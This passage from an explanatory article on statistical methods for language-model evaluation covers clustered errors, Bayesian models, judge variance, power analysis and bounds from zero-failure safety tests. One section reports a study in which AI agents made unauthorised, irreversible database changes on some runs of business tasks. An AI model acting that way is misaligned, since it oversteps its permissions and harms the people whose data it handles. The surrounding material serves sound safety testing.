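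A developer checking whether an update has broken an agent on a fixed list of tasks can use the smaller figure, but a claim that an agent is too weak at hacking to be dangerous needs the larger one. Published intervals often use the smaller figure anyway. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* lists several benchmarks that report only the variation between reruns, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI agents on machine learning work. OpenAI similarly resamples the attempts at each problem to compute the intervals in its system cards, and warns that they can be too narrow.

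The same choice arises for groups of questions, such as the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. An evaluator interested in just those subjects does not need to treat them as clusters, but one who wants to generalize to other subjects has only 14 independent observations of how subjects differ.

### Too few clusters

Fourteen clusters may be too few for the formula itself. Apart from a negligible adjustment, it is equivalent to adding up the deviations from the average score within each cluster, squaring each total, and dividing the sum of the squares by n²:

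clustered variance = (1/n²) Σ_c (total deviation in cluster c)²

The variance estimate is therefore computed from one number per cluster, however many questions each cluster contains. If every question is about the same passage, the deviations sum to zero by definition, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. With G independent clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G times the true variance, which is one half for two clusters and nine tenths for ten.

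Multiplying by G/(G − 1) corrects the variance estimate on average, but an estimate from a handful of clusters still varies widely from one sample to another. To allow for this, the evaluator can replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five. These adjustments can still fail if the clusters differ greatly in size, because one large cluster may dominate the result.

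MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on clustered standard errors can produce far more false positives than intended and, less commonly, far fewer. They discuss three versions of the formula. In simulations, the version based on the jackknife, which recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn, typically gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious.

The same problem appears in simulated language model evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) generated results for models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When the questions were grouped into tasks of varying difficulty and there was little data, both the usual and the clustered intervals contained the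 true accuracy less often than intended. The paper recommends Bayesian methods for such cases.

### Resampling whole clusters

An evaluator can avoid the formula by using a bootstrap that draws whole clusters, such as passages with all their questions, instead of single questions. This preserves the correlation between questions on the same passage. The standard deviation of the results across many resamples estimates the standard error.

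Kaplan used this method to resample the 30 original questions, each with all its paraphrases. If the intraclass correlation were 0.5, the 180 paraphrases would give only about as much precision as 51 independent questions. Chandrahas's evaluation software includes a function for the same purpose that works for both repeated answers and shared passages.

When there are too few clusters, a bootstrap that draws whole clusters underestimates the variance, much as the formula does. With five passages, for example, every round draws from the same five. For most regression analyses, including simple comparisons of averages, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend also using the wild cluster bootstrap. This method keeps every cluster in place and simulates data with no real effect, most commonly by randomly flipping the sign of all the deviations in a cluster together.

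Even this method needs more than a few clusters. Five clusters allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Each pattern and its opposite give equally extreme results, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. A comparison of two models on five passages could therefore never be significant at the 5% level.

### Mixed-effects models

Another approach is to describe the sources of variation explicitly. In a mixed-effects model, a score might be

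score = overall average + effect of the language model + effect of the passage + effect of the question + remainder

The evaluator estimates a separate effect for each language model, but assumes that the passage and question effects come from normal distributions and estimates each distribution's spread.

Mandujano Reyes shows how the mixed model relates to Miller's formula. If the passage effects have variance τ², any two questions on the same passage have covariance τ². A passage with n_c questions has n_c(n_c − 1) ordered pairs, so the cross-terms sum on average to Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1)τ², and the two methods agree. Comparing their results is still a useful check, because the mixed model uses a single τ² for all passages and the methods can disagree when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others have varied ones.

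A fitted model can also miss real clustering. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes found that the software sometimes estimated the spread of the cluster effects as zero. The model then treated all the questions as independent, without warning. Mandujano Reyes switched to calculating Miller's formula directly.

NIST applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Because each answer was scored right or wrong, it modeled the log odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), as a sum of effects, which keeps every predicted probability p between 0 and 1. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed model gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging. Its confidence intervals for accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark were narrower than those from averaging several trials per question, which were narrower than those from the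 usual formula. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

The fitted model also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. An evaluator who used those labels to stratify a sample would therefore gain little.

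### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before the test, and updates it with the data. The evaluator can use the resulting posterior distribution to calculate the probability that a model's success rate exceeds, for example, a safety threshold of 25%. In a hierarchical version, the effects of tasks, benchmarks and subject areas each have their own distribution.

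The estimates for small groups then borrow information from the others, which is called partial pooling. Suppose a model averages 60% across many benchmarks and true scores on them typically differ from this average by ten points. On a new benchmark with only ten questions, it gets nine right. In a simplified calculation, the new result receives a weight of

between-benchmark variance / (between-benchmark variance + sampling variance) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.024) = 0.29

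so the estimate for this benchmark is 60 + 0.29 × 30, or about 69%. With 1,000 questions and the same 90% score, the estimate would be almost 90%. Partial pooling reduces the average error across all the benchmarks, but it can hide an exception. If the model really is unusually good at one dangerous task and the evaluator has few runs of it, the estimate for that task will be too low.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for such models, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The paper first applies the framework to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 answers to coding questions and 6,768 to reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). A simple average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of them were to reasoning questions. The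 hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. The interval is wide because results from two domains are weak evidence about performance in others. Its exact width depends heavily on the prior, because two domains are also too few to estimate well how much domains vary.

The second application compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each. GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a reading benchmark. Ordinary t-tests identified the same two differences. Partial pooling had little to correct because each benchmark had so much data.

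A hierarchical model accounts only for the levels that the analyst includes. In this analysis, one of the four benchmarks, RACE-H, has several questions per passage, but the model had no passage effect. Miller's ratio of 1.10 suggests that this omission made little difference here, but leaving out the passages in DROP would matter much more. The hierarchical model also used only the number of correct answers on each benchmark, which loses the benefit of pairing the two evaluated models' answers.

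The third application used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants that use tools. Four models attempted the tasks at various levels of reasoning effort, with about ten runs per task in each condition and 11,650 runs in total. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model, in which runs under the same conditions share one success rate, fits this pattern poorly. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1.

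According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, the beta-binomial model was expected to predict new data better than the ordinary one, and more reasoning effort improved performance in some models but not all. A large trial of AI help with laboratory biology also used a Bayesian model to pool results across tasks.

In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs caution because a model tested on very few questions has a wide interval that could contain almost any other model's. A weak test could therefore lead an evaluator to declare two different models equivalent.

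### When one judge grades every answer

Clustering by passage still assumes that different passages are independent. If a single LLM judge grades every answer, its leniency affects all the scores, and the whole test becomes one cluster. Estimating how much judges differ requires grades from more than one judge. Using a single prompt template causes the same problem.

*Hidden Measurement Error* deals with this by varying these choices in a small pilot and fitting a mixed model to the results. To the variation between questions and between repeated answers, it adds variation from the judge, the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the harness, which is the program that gives an agent its instructions and tools. It also includes interactions, such as a judge being strict about some answers but not others. A simplified version of its formula is

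variance = Q/n + J/M + P/V + I/(nM) + …

for n questions, M judges and V prompt wordings. Q, J and P are the variances between questions, judges and prompts, and I measures how much the judges' disagreement changes from question to question. Adding questions reduces the first and last of these terms but leaves J/M and P/V unchanged.

According to Kaplan, the paper found that typical standard errors are 40–60% too small. The paper itself gives 53–70% for two of its examples, safety ratings and judgements of political ideology, where the corrected standard errors were about two to three times as large as the usual ones.

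In the safety example, three LLM judges rated 141 answers from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and their interactions with questions and prompts brought the total to 73%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats would require 120 times as many ratings as the original design and add only about five percentage points to that reduction. The 73% is uncertain because three judges are very few clusters, and leaving out one judge at a time changed it to between 68% and 83%.

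With only one judge and one prompt, collecting more data can make an interval less reliable. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena matches, the target was the average over three judges and five prompts. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed them around that one judge's average.

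The correction for prompts depends on which prompts count as equivalent. On MMLU, which needs no judge, four prompt wordings gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained by prompts to 70%. The paper excludes this prompt because it changed the format of the answers.

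For agents, the harness can matter as much as small differences between models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard include only the variation between reruns. For 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, these intervals do not overlap. *Hidden Measurement Error* reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models in six harnesses and found that some harnesses suited particular models better, an effect with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When the intervals also included variation between tasks and harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. The leaderboard's intervals are therefore too narrow to support a claim that one model is better than another at command-line work in general. However, overlap alone does not rule out a significant paired difference, and a user committed to one harness can ignore how the models would perform in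 others.

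## How large a test must be to detect an effect

Before running a test, an evaluator can use a power analysis to calculate how many questions they need to detect an effect of a given size. The number is often discouragingly large. In the earlier paired example, model A beat model B by five points on 500 questions. If the true gap is five points, a test of that size would find a significant difference only about 69% of the time.

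### The sample-size formula

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ between two models, at the usual 5% significance level. Let SE be the standard error of the average per-question difference. The observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × SE.

If the true gap is δ, the gaps observed in repeated tests follow a normal curve centred on δ with a standard deviation of SE. On any normal curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The test therefore has 80% power when the significance threshold falls exactly at that point:

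1.96 × SE = δ − 0.84 × SE

This gives δ = 2.80 × SE. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the per-question differences and n is the number of questions. Solving for n gives the sample-size formula:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. If the number of questions is fixed, the evaluator can instead solve for δ, which gives the minimum detectable effect:

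minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(V/n)

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the test needs about a third more questions.

In the paired example V was 0.2075, so the minimum detectable effect with 500 questions is 5.7 points. Detecting a five-point gap with 80% power takes about 650 questions, and a two-point gap takes about 4,070. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

Wang's rule of thumb makes rough planning easy. For two models of similar accuracy p that each answer every question once, V is about p(1 − p), which gives these numbers of questions:

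| True gap (points) | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 785 | 283 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 785 |
| 2 | 4,906 | 1,766 |
| 1 | 19,622 | 7,064 |

An observed gap can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. In the 500-question example, any observed gap above 4.0 points is significant. But if the true gap were 4.0 points, half of all tests would produce a smaller one, so the power would be 50%. This happened on HellaSwag, where two open models differed by 0.46 points with a p-value of 0.049. By Kotawala's calculation, the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

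### Pairing, repeats and clusters in the formula

All the methods for reducing noise work by making V smaller. Miller writes it as a sum of three parts:

V = Var(x_A − x_B) + answer noise of A / K_A + answer noise of B / K_B

Here x_A and x_B are again the models' long-run average scores on a question, and K_A and K_B are how many answers each model gives to it. Pairing reduces the first part, and repeats reduce the other two.

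Miller's first example has no answer noise, because the evaluator scores both models by exact probabilities. With Var(x_A − x_B) = 1/9, detecting a three-point gap takes

n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The 1/9 should be 1/12, as the section on pairing explained, which lowers the number to 727. But most evaluations use sampled answers. If each model gives one answer per question, with answer noise of 1/6, V rises from Miller's 1/9 to 4/9 and the test needs about 3,900 questions.

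The other example has 198 questions and the same answer noise. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5 (or from 13.3 to 7.6 without intermediate rounding). Unlimited answers per question would lower it only to 6.6. The evaluator could also reach 7.6 points with one answer to each of about 610 questions, which would take about 610 answers per model instead of 1,980.

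If the questions come in clusters, the evaluator multiplies V by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size. For a comparison, ρ is the correlation between the per-question differences in the same cluster.

Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, with an average of 859 questions each, as clusters. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models differed by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects. With ρ at 0.036, the design effect was 31.5 and the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models before the correction for clustering, and six after it. The correction matters only for claims that go beyond these 14 subjects.

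Kotawala also warns about a shortcut some people use that gives only about half the number of questions needed. It starts from a formula with one model's variance and multiplies by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing, where ρ is now the correlation between the two models' scores. The result is too small because the variance of a difference includes the noise of both models. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the test needs 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gives 515.

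### Where the inputs come from

The evaluator chooses δ, ideally as the smallest gap that would change a decision. The gap observed in a pilot is a poor substitute because it is very noisy. Calculating a finished test's power from the observed gap adds no information, because the p-value already determines the result. A p-value of 0.05, for example, always gives an "observed power" of about 50%.

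An evaluator must estimate V from data or assume a value for it. When answers are scored as right or wrong, V equals the proportion of questions that exactly one model gets right, minus δ², as in the 500-question example. The evaluator therefore mainly needs to predict that proportion.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, compared several ways to estimate how often two models will agree on a test. One is to run both models on a validation set, a separate collection of similar questions. Among 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the rate of agreement between two models on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their rate of agreement on the test questions. An evaluator who cannot run the other model can use past results instead. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a regression fitted to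 earlier models' results explained 97% of the variation in agreement, but only 69% of the variation in how much new models improved.

A pilot gives only an estimate, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin to the number of questions the pilot suggests. The margin may need to be large. If two models disagree on 10 of 100 pilot questions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. If it is 17%, the full test would need about 70% more questions than the pilot suggests.

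Pilots can also estimate the effect of clustering. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants made from each template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points between draws of 100 problems from only ten templates.

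Pilots on 15 other source questions typically predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. Individual pilots were wrong by up to 16%, and pilots with only six source questions were often much worse. The textbook design effect alone gives a factor of 2.77, which is too low because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. A draw of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, so different draws overlapped and their scores varied less than the formula assumes.

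A pilot can require more answers than the evaluation itself. Qiu's pilot took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one 100-problem evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator will reuse the result. Using earlier results on the same benchmark requires no new answers. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems predicted the extra noise from drawing 40 tasks from only two code repositories nearly as well as results from ten. The prediction was accurate for a typical new system, but individual systems varied considerably.

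When no formula fits the planned analysis, the evaluator can estimate power by simulation. Card and colleagues assume an effect and a level of noise, generate thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, and run the planned test on each. The share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power. Repeating this with several plausible assumptions shows how much the plan depends on them.

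### When the baseline rate is wrong

A wrong guess about the baseline accuracy hardly changes the required test size when accuracy is near 50%, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.24 at 40%. When failures are rare, a wrong guess can make the planned test far too small or too large.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new safeguard halves the rate of harmful answers. The old and new versions each answer a separate set of n prompts. If the old rate is p, the variances of the two versions add up to roughly 1.5p, and the effect to detect is p/2. The formula then gives

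n ≈ 7.85 × 1.5p / (p/2)² ≈ 47 / p

The required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the baseline rate. With the exact variances, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes about 550 prompts per version, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670. If the developer expects a rate of 8% and uses 550 prompts per version, but the true rate is 1%, the power falls from 80% to about 16%, so the test would probably find no significant effect even if the safeguard halved the rate as hoped.

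Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this calculation to eight safety test suites with up to 2,100 prompts. Four had adequate power to detect a drop from 8% to 4%, but none had adequate power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. For the smaller drop, power ranged from 15% to 59%, even with a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so needs fewer prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, had 23% power. The rates are assumed, not measured, and two of the suites measure something other than harmful answers, so these figures indicate what tests of these sizes can detect, not how good each suite is.

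Testing both versions on the same prompts would reduce the number of prompts needed. If the safeguard prevented half of the failures and caused no new ones, and answers did not vary between runs, their results would differ on only 0.5% of prompts. The test would then need about 1,560 prompts instead of 4,670. In practice, some prompts would fail only by chance, so the reduction would be smaller.

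A developer who is unsure of the baseline failure rate should either measure it in a pilot first or plan for the lowest plausible value. A pilot with no failures gives only an upper limit on the rate, which has to be calculated separately.

### Tests that were too small

Card and colleagues gave an early warning that many language-processing experiments had too little power. They calculated the minimum detectable effect of each accuracy test in GLUE against the best model of May 2020, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record:

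| Test | Examples | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (inference) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from adequately powered comparisons, and that about 51% would have been statistically significant. Most of the papers did not report a significance test on the test data.

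Studies that used human ratings were also small. Of 117 comparisons at a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 or fewer items. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. With typical disagreement between raters, that design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

Later studies found similar problems in evaluations of language models. Wang concludes that leading evaluations often have low power, which is consistent with Kotawala's finding that 11 of 40 comparisons fell short of the 80% standard. Neither study covers all evaluations, and low power is mostly a problem for close comparisons, which also decide the order at the top of a leaderboard.

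Some researchers now report the smallest effect their tests could detect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models do not mention in their answers, gives the minimum detectable effect for a range of sample sizes. Its experiments used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs at the final stage and found effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points. The smallest effects appeared only in experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections for multiple testing, so the other experiments could easily have missed biases of that size.

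### What low power does to significant results

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Suppose again that extra training has improved the second of the two model copies from the first section by five points. With 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is 5.8 points, so only an observed gap above 11.3 points is significant. Every significant gap is therefore more than twice the true improvement.

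The normal curve gives the average size of the significant gaps, and how often they point the wrong way:

| Questions | Power | Average significant gap (points) | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 19.7 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 14% | 14.2 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 41% | 7.7 | less than 0.1% |
| 1,047 | 80% | 5.6 | almost none |

The true improvement is five points in every row. With 50 questions, significant results overstate it almost fourfold on average, and about one in 19 significant results favours the worse copy. With 80% power, significant results overstate the improvement by only about 12% on average.

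When a test has low power, a significant result can exaggerate the true difference, which statisticians call a Type M (magnitude) error, or reverse its direction, which they call a Type S (sign) error. In an example from Card and colleagues, two models agree on 90% of 500 questions and truly differ by two points. The power is about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

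If researchers publish only their significant results, the published improvements will on average be too large. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this in the human-rating studies. Smaller studies reported slightly larger effects, but the correlation was weak and not significant.

Exaggerated results can also lead researchers to make the next experiment too small. A researcher who finds a 14-point gap with 100 questions might plan a follow-up that can detect 14 points, which takes only about 130 questions. If the true improvement is five points, the follow-up has a power of about 17%. It will probably fail to confirm the finding, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that there was no improvement.

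### Small samples

All these calculations assume that average scores follow a normal curve, an assumption that can be badly wrong for small tests. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

Tests this small are common because difficult questions are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues cite FrontierMath, which has about 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three. For the simulations mentioned in the section on clusters, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

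The usual 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage with 100 questions and were even less reliable with fewer. The bootstrap also performed poorly on small tests, because resampling a few answers cannot produce outcomes missing from the sample. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

Better intervals for a single model are easy to calculate. For 19 right answers out of 20, they are:

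| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% |

The Wilson interval contains every candidate accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. The standard error is calculated from the candidate accuracy instead of the observed score, so the interval's width is never zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes any accuracy that would produce a score at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

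The Bayesian method first treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After the test, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong ones, here 20 and 2. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or Wilson's.

For comparisons between two models, the usual intervals were again too narrow in small tests. Fisher's exact test, which suits models tested on separate questions, was too conservative. The Bayesian method draws thousands of pairs of accuracies, one from each model's posterior, and subtracts one from the other. The share of pairs in which model A's accuracy is higher estimates the probability that A is better. Another version accounts for the correlation between the results of models tested on the same questions, and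 a third handles clustered questions.

The simulation favours the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution used as the prior for those intervals. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak. The Bayesian intervals became less accurate, but their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal approximation.

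Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They deliberately give no exact cut-off, and argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse for large tests. Arawjo disagrees on the last point, reporting that a Bayesian paired method for right-or-wrong answers gets worse above about 125 questions. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations stopped at 100 questions, so they could not have shown this. Arawjo's software chooses a method based on the sample size and type of score, and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

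The normal approximation is good enough for many comparisons of ordinary size. In Kotawala's 500-question simulations, the standard McNemar test had 79% power, compared with the 80% that the formula predicted. Kotawala also repeatedly drew samples of the size the formula recommended for three real pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, and the power was between 80% and 83%.

The normal approximation can be poor even on a large test if very few answers are failures. For 50 right answers out of 100, the normal and Wilson intervals differ by about 0.2 percentage points at each end. For two harmful answers to 500 prompts, the normal interval runs from −0.2% to 1.0% and the Wilson interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. The normal interval is too low at both ends, so an evaluator who used it would underestimate how high the rate of harmful answers could be.

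## What it means to observe no failures

A safety test often ends with no failures because the model refused every harmful request or never completed the dangerous task. The usual formula then gives a failure rate and standard error of zero, however short the test was. But a model that fails only occasionally can easily pass a short test, so evaluators need another way to work out how high its failure rate could be.

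### The bound from zero failures

Suppose a model fails on each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can rule out any rate at which a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

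| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. The bound is also one-sided, whereas the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end after ten runs without a failure is higher, at 31%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 runs if none fail, but 473 if one does.

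As with any interval, the bound depends on whether the runs are meant to represent only the tasks tested or all tasks of that kind. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs on each of ten tasks without a failure. Its average failure rate on those ten tasks is then below 0.3%. But if agents tend to fail a given task either always or never, the test provides only ten observations about tasks of that kind, and the agent could still fail on up to 26% of them.

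### Small rates and repeated attempts

The chance of at least one failure in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the failure rate. If p is 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.996% for 1,000. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in a hundred attempts will therefore give them to almost anyone who keeps asking, unless something stops them. Heavy use also makes rare failures likely. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

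*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

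Grading errors may account for some of these answers. An LLM judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. This judge flagged so few of Olmo's answers that its error rate was probably well below one in 10,000.

Agents also fail intermittently. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 business tasks over 2,128 runs, and compared the database before and after each run to detect unauthorised, irreversible changes. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the development data, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once, and a single run of one of these would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% in a separate confirmation set, which had only five such combinations.

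Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any damage. Fourteen of the 20 tasks had only eight runs per model, and eight clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 31%. Some combinations of model and task that showed no damage may therefore be unsafe.

### Testing whether a capability is absent

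A small significance test that starts by assuming no effect will usually fail to detect one, and people can mistake that for evidence of safety. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead start by assuming that a model succeeds at a dangerous task at or above some threshold rate. Their test concludes that the rate is lower only if so few successes would be improbable at the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a test of fewer than 299 runs can't show that the rate is lower at the 5% significance level, even if the model never succeeds.

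Power here means the chance of clearing a model whose true rate is below the threshold. If the evaluator does 299 runs and allows no successes, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% passes 22% of the time. With 473 runs and one success allowed, the 0.1% model passes 92% of the time. Either test wrongly clears a model with a 1% rate about 5% of the time.

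Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

The evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who repeats a failed 299-run test and reports only the second attempt gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the chance of wrongly clearing a 1% model to almost 10%. A sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem and lets the evaluator check the results after every run. It tracks the ratio

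probability of the results at an acceptable rate / probability of the results at the threshold rate

Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.1% and the threshold is 1%. Each clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success at the dangerous task multiplies it by 0.1. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 20 and stops without clearing it if the ratio falls to 0.2. With these limits, the chance of clearing a model with a 1% rate is at most 5%, and the chance of failing to clear one with a 0.1% rate is at most 20%. The rule works for the same reason as the one based on the imaginary gambler's winnings in the section on comparing models.

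If the model never succeeds, this test ends after 332 runs, 30% fewer than the 473 needed by the smallest fixed test that meets both limits. A success within the first 77 runs ends the test immediately, and a later success adds about 255 runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

If a model has ten dangerous capabilities at the threshold rate, and each test has a 5% chance of missing the capability it tests for, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 40% when the tests are independent. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.5%, which raises the number of clean runs needed per capability from 299 to 528. The Simes correction is less strict because it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 2 × 0.05/10, and so on. However, the basic Simes test only shows that at least one of the ten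 rates is below the threshold.

These corrections matter when the evaluator makes a separate claim about each capability. A single claim that all ten are below the threshold needs no correction. It is wrong only if at least one capability is really at or above the threshold, and that capability had at most a 5% chance of passing its own test.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur measures the value of a clean result by how much it should change someone's beliefs. Suppose the failure rate is either an elevated rate p or an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is

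Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds that the failure rate is elevated by the likelihood ratio Λ. If the elevated rate is 1% and the alternative is 0.5%, observing no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives Λ = 0.07, which lowers a 50% probability of the elevated rate to about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 43.5%.

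Kaur calculates how many prompts a clean result needs to meet various standards, with r set to one half:

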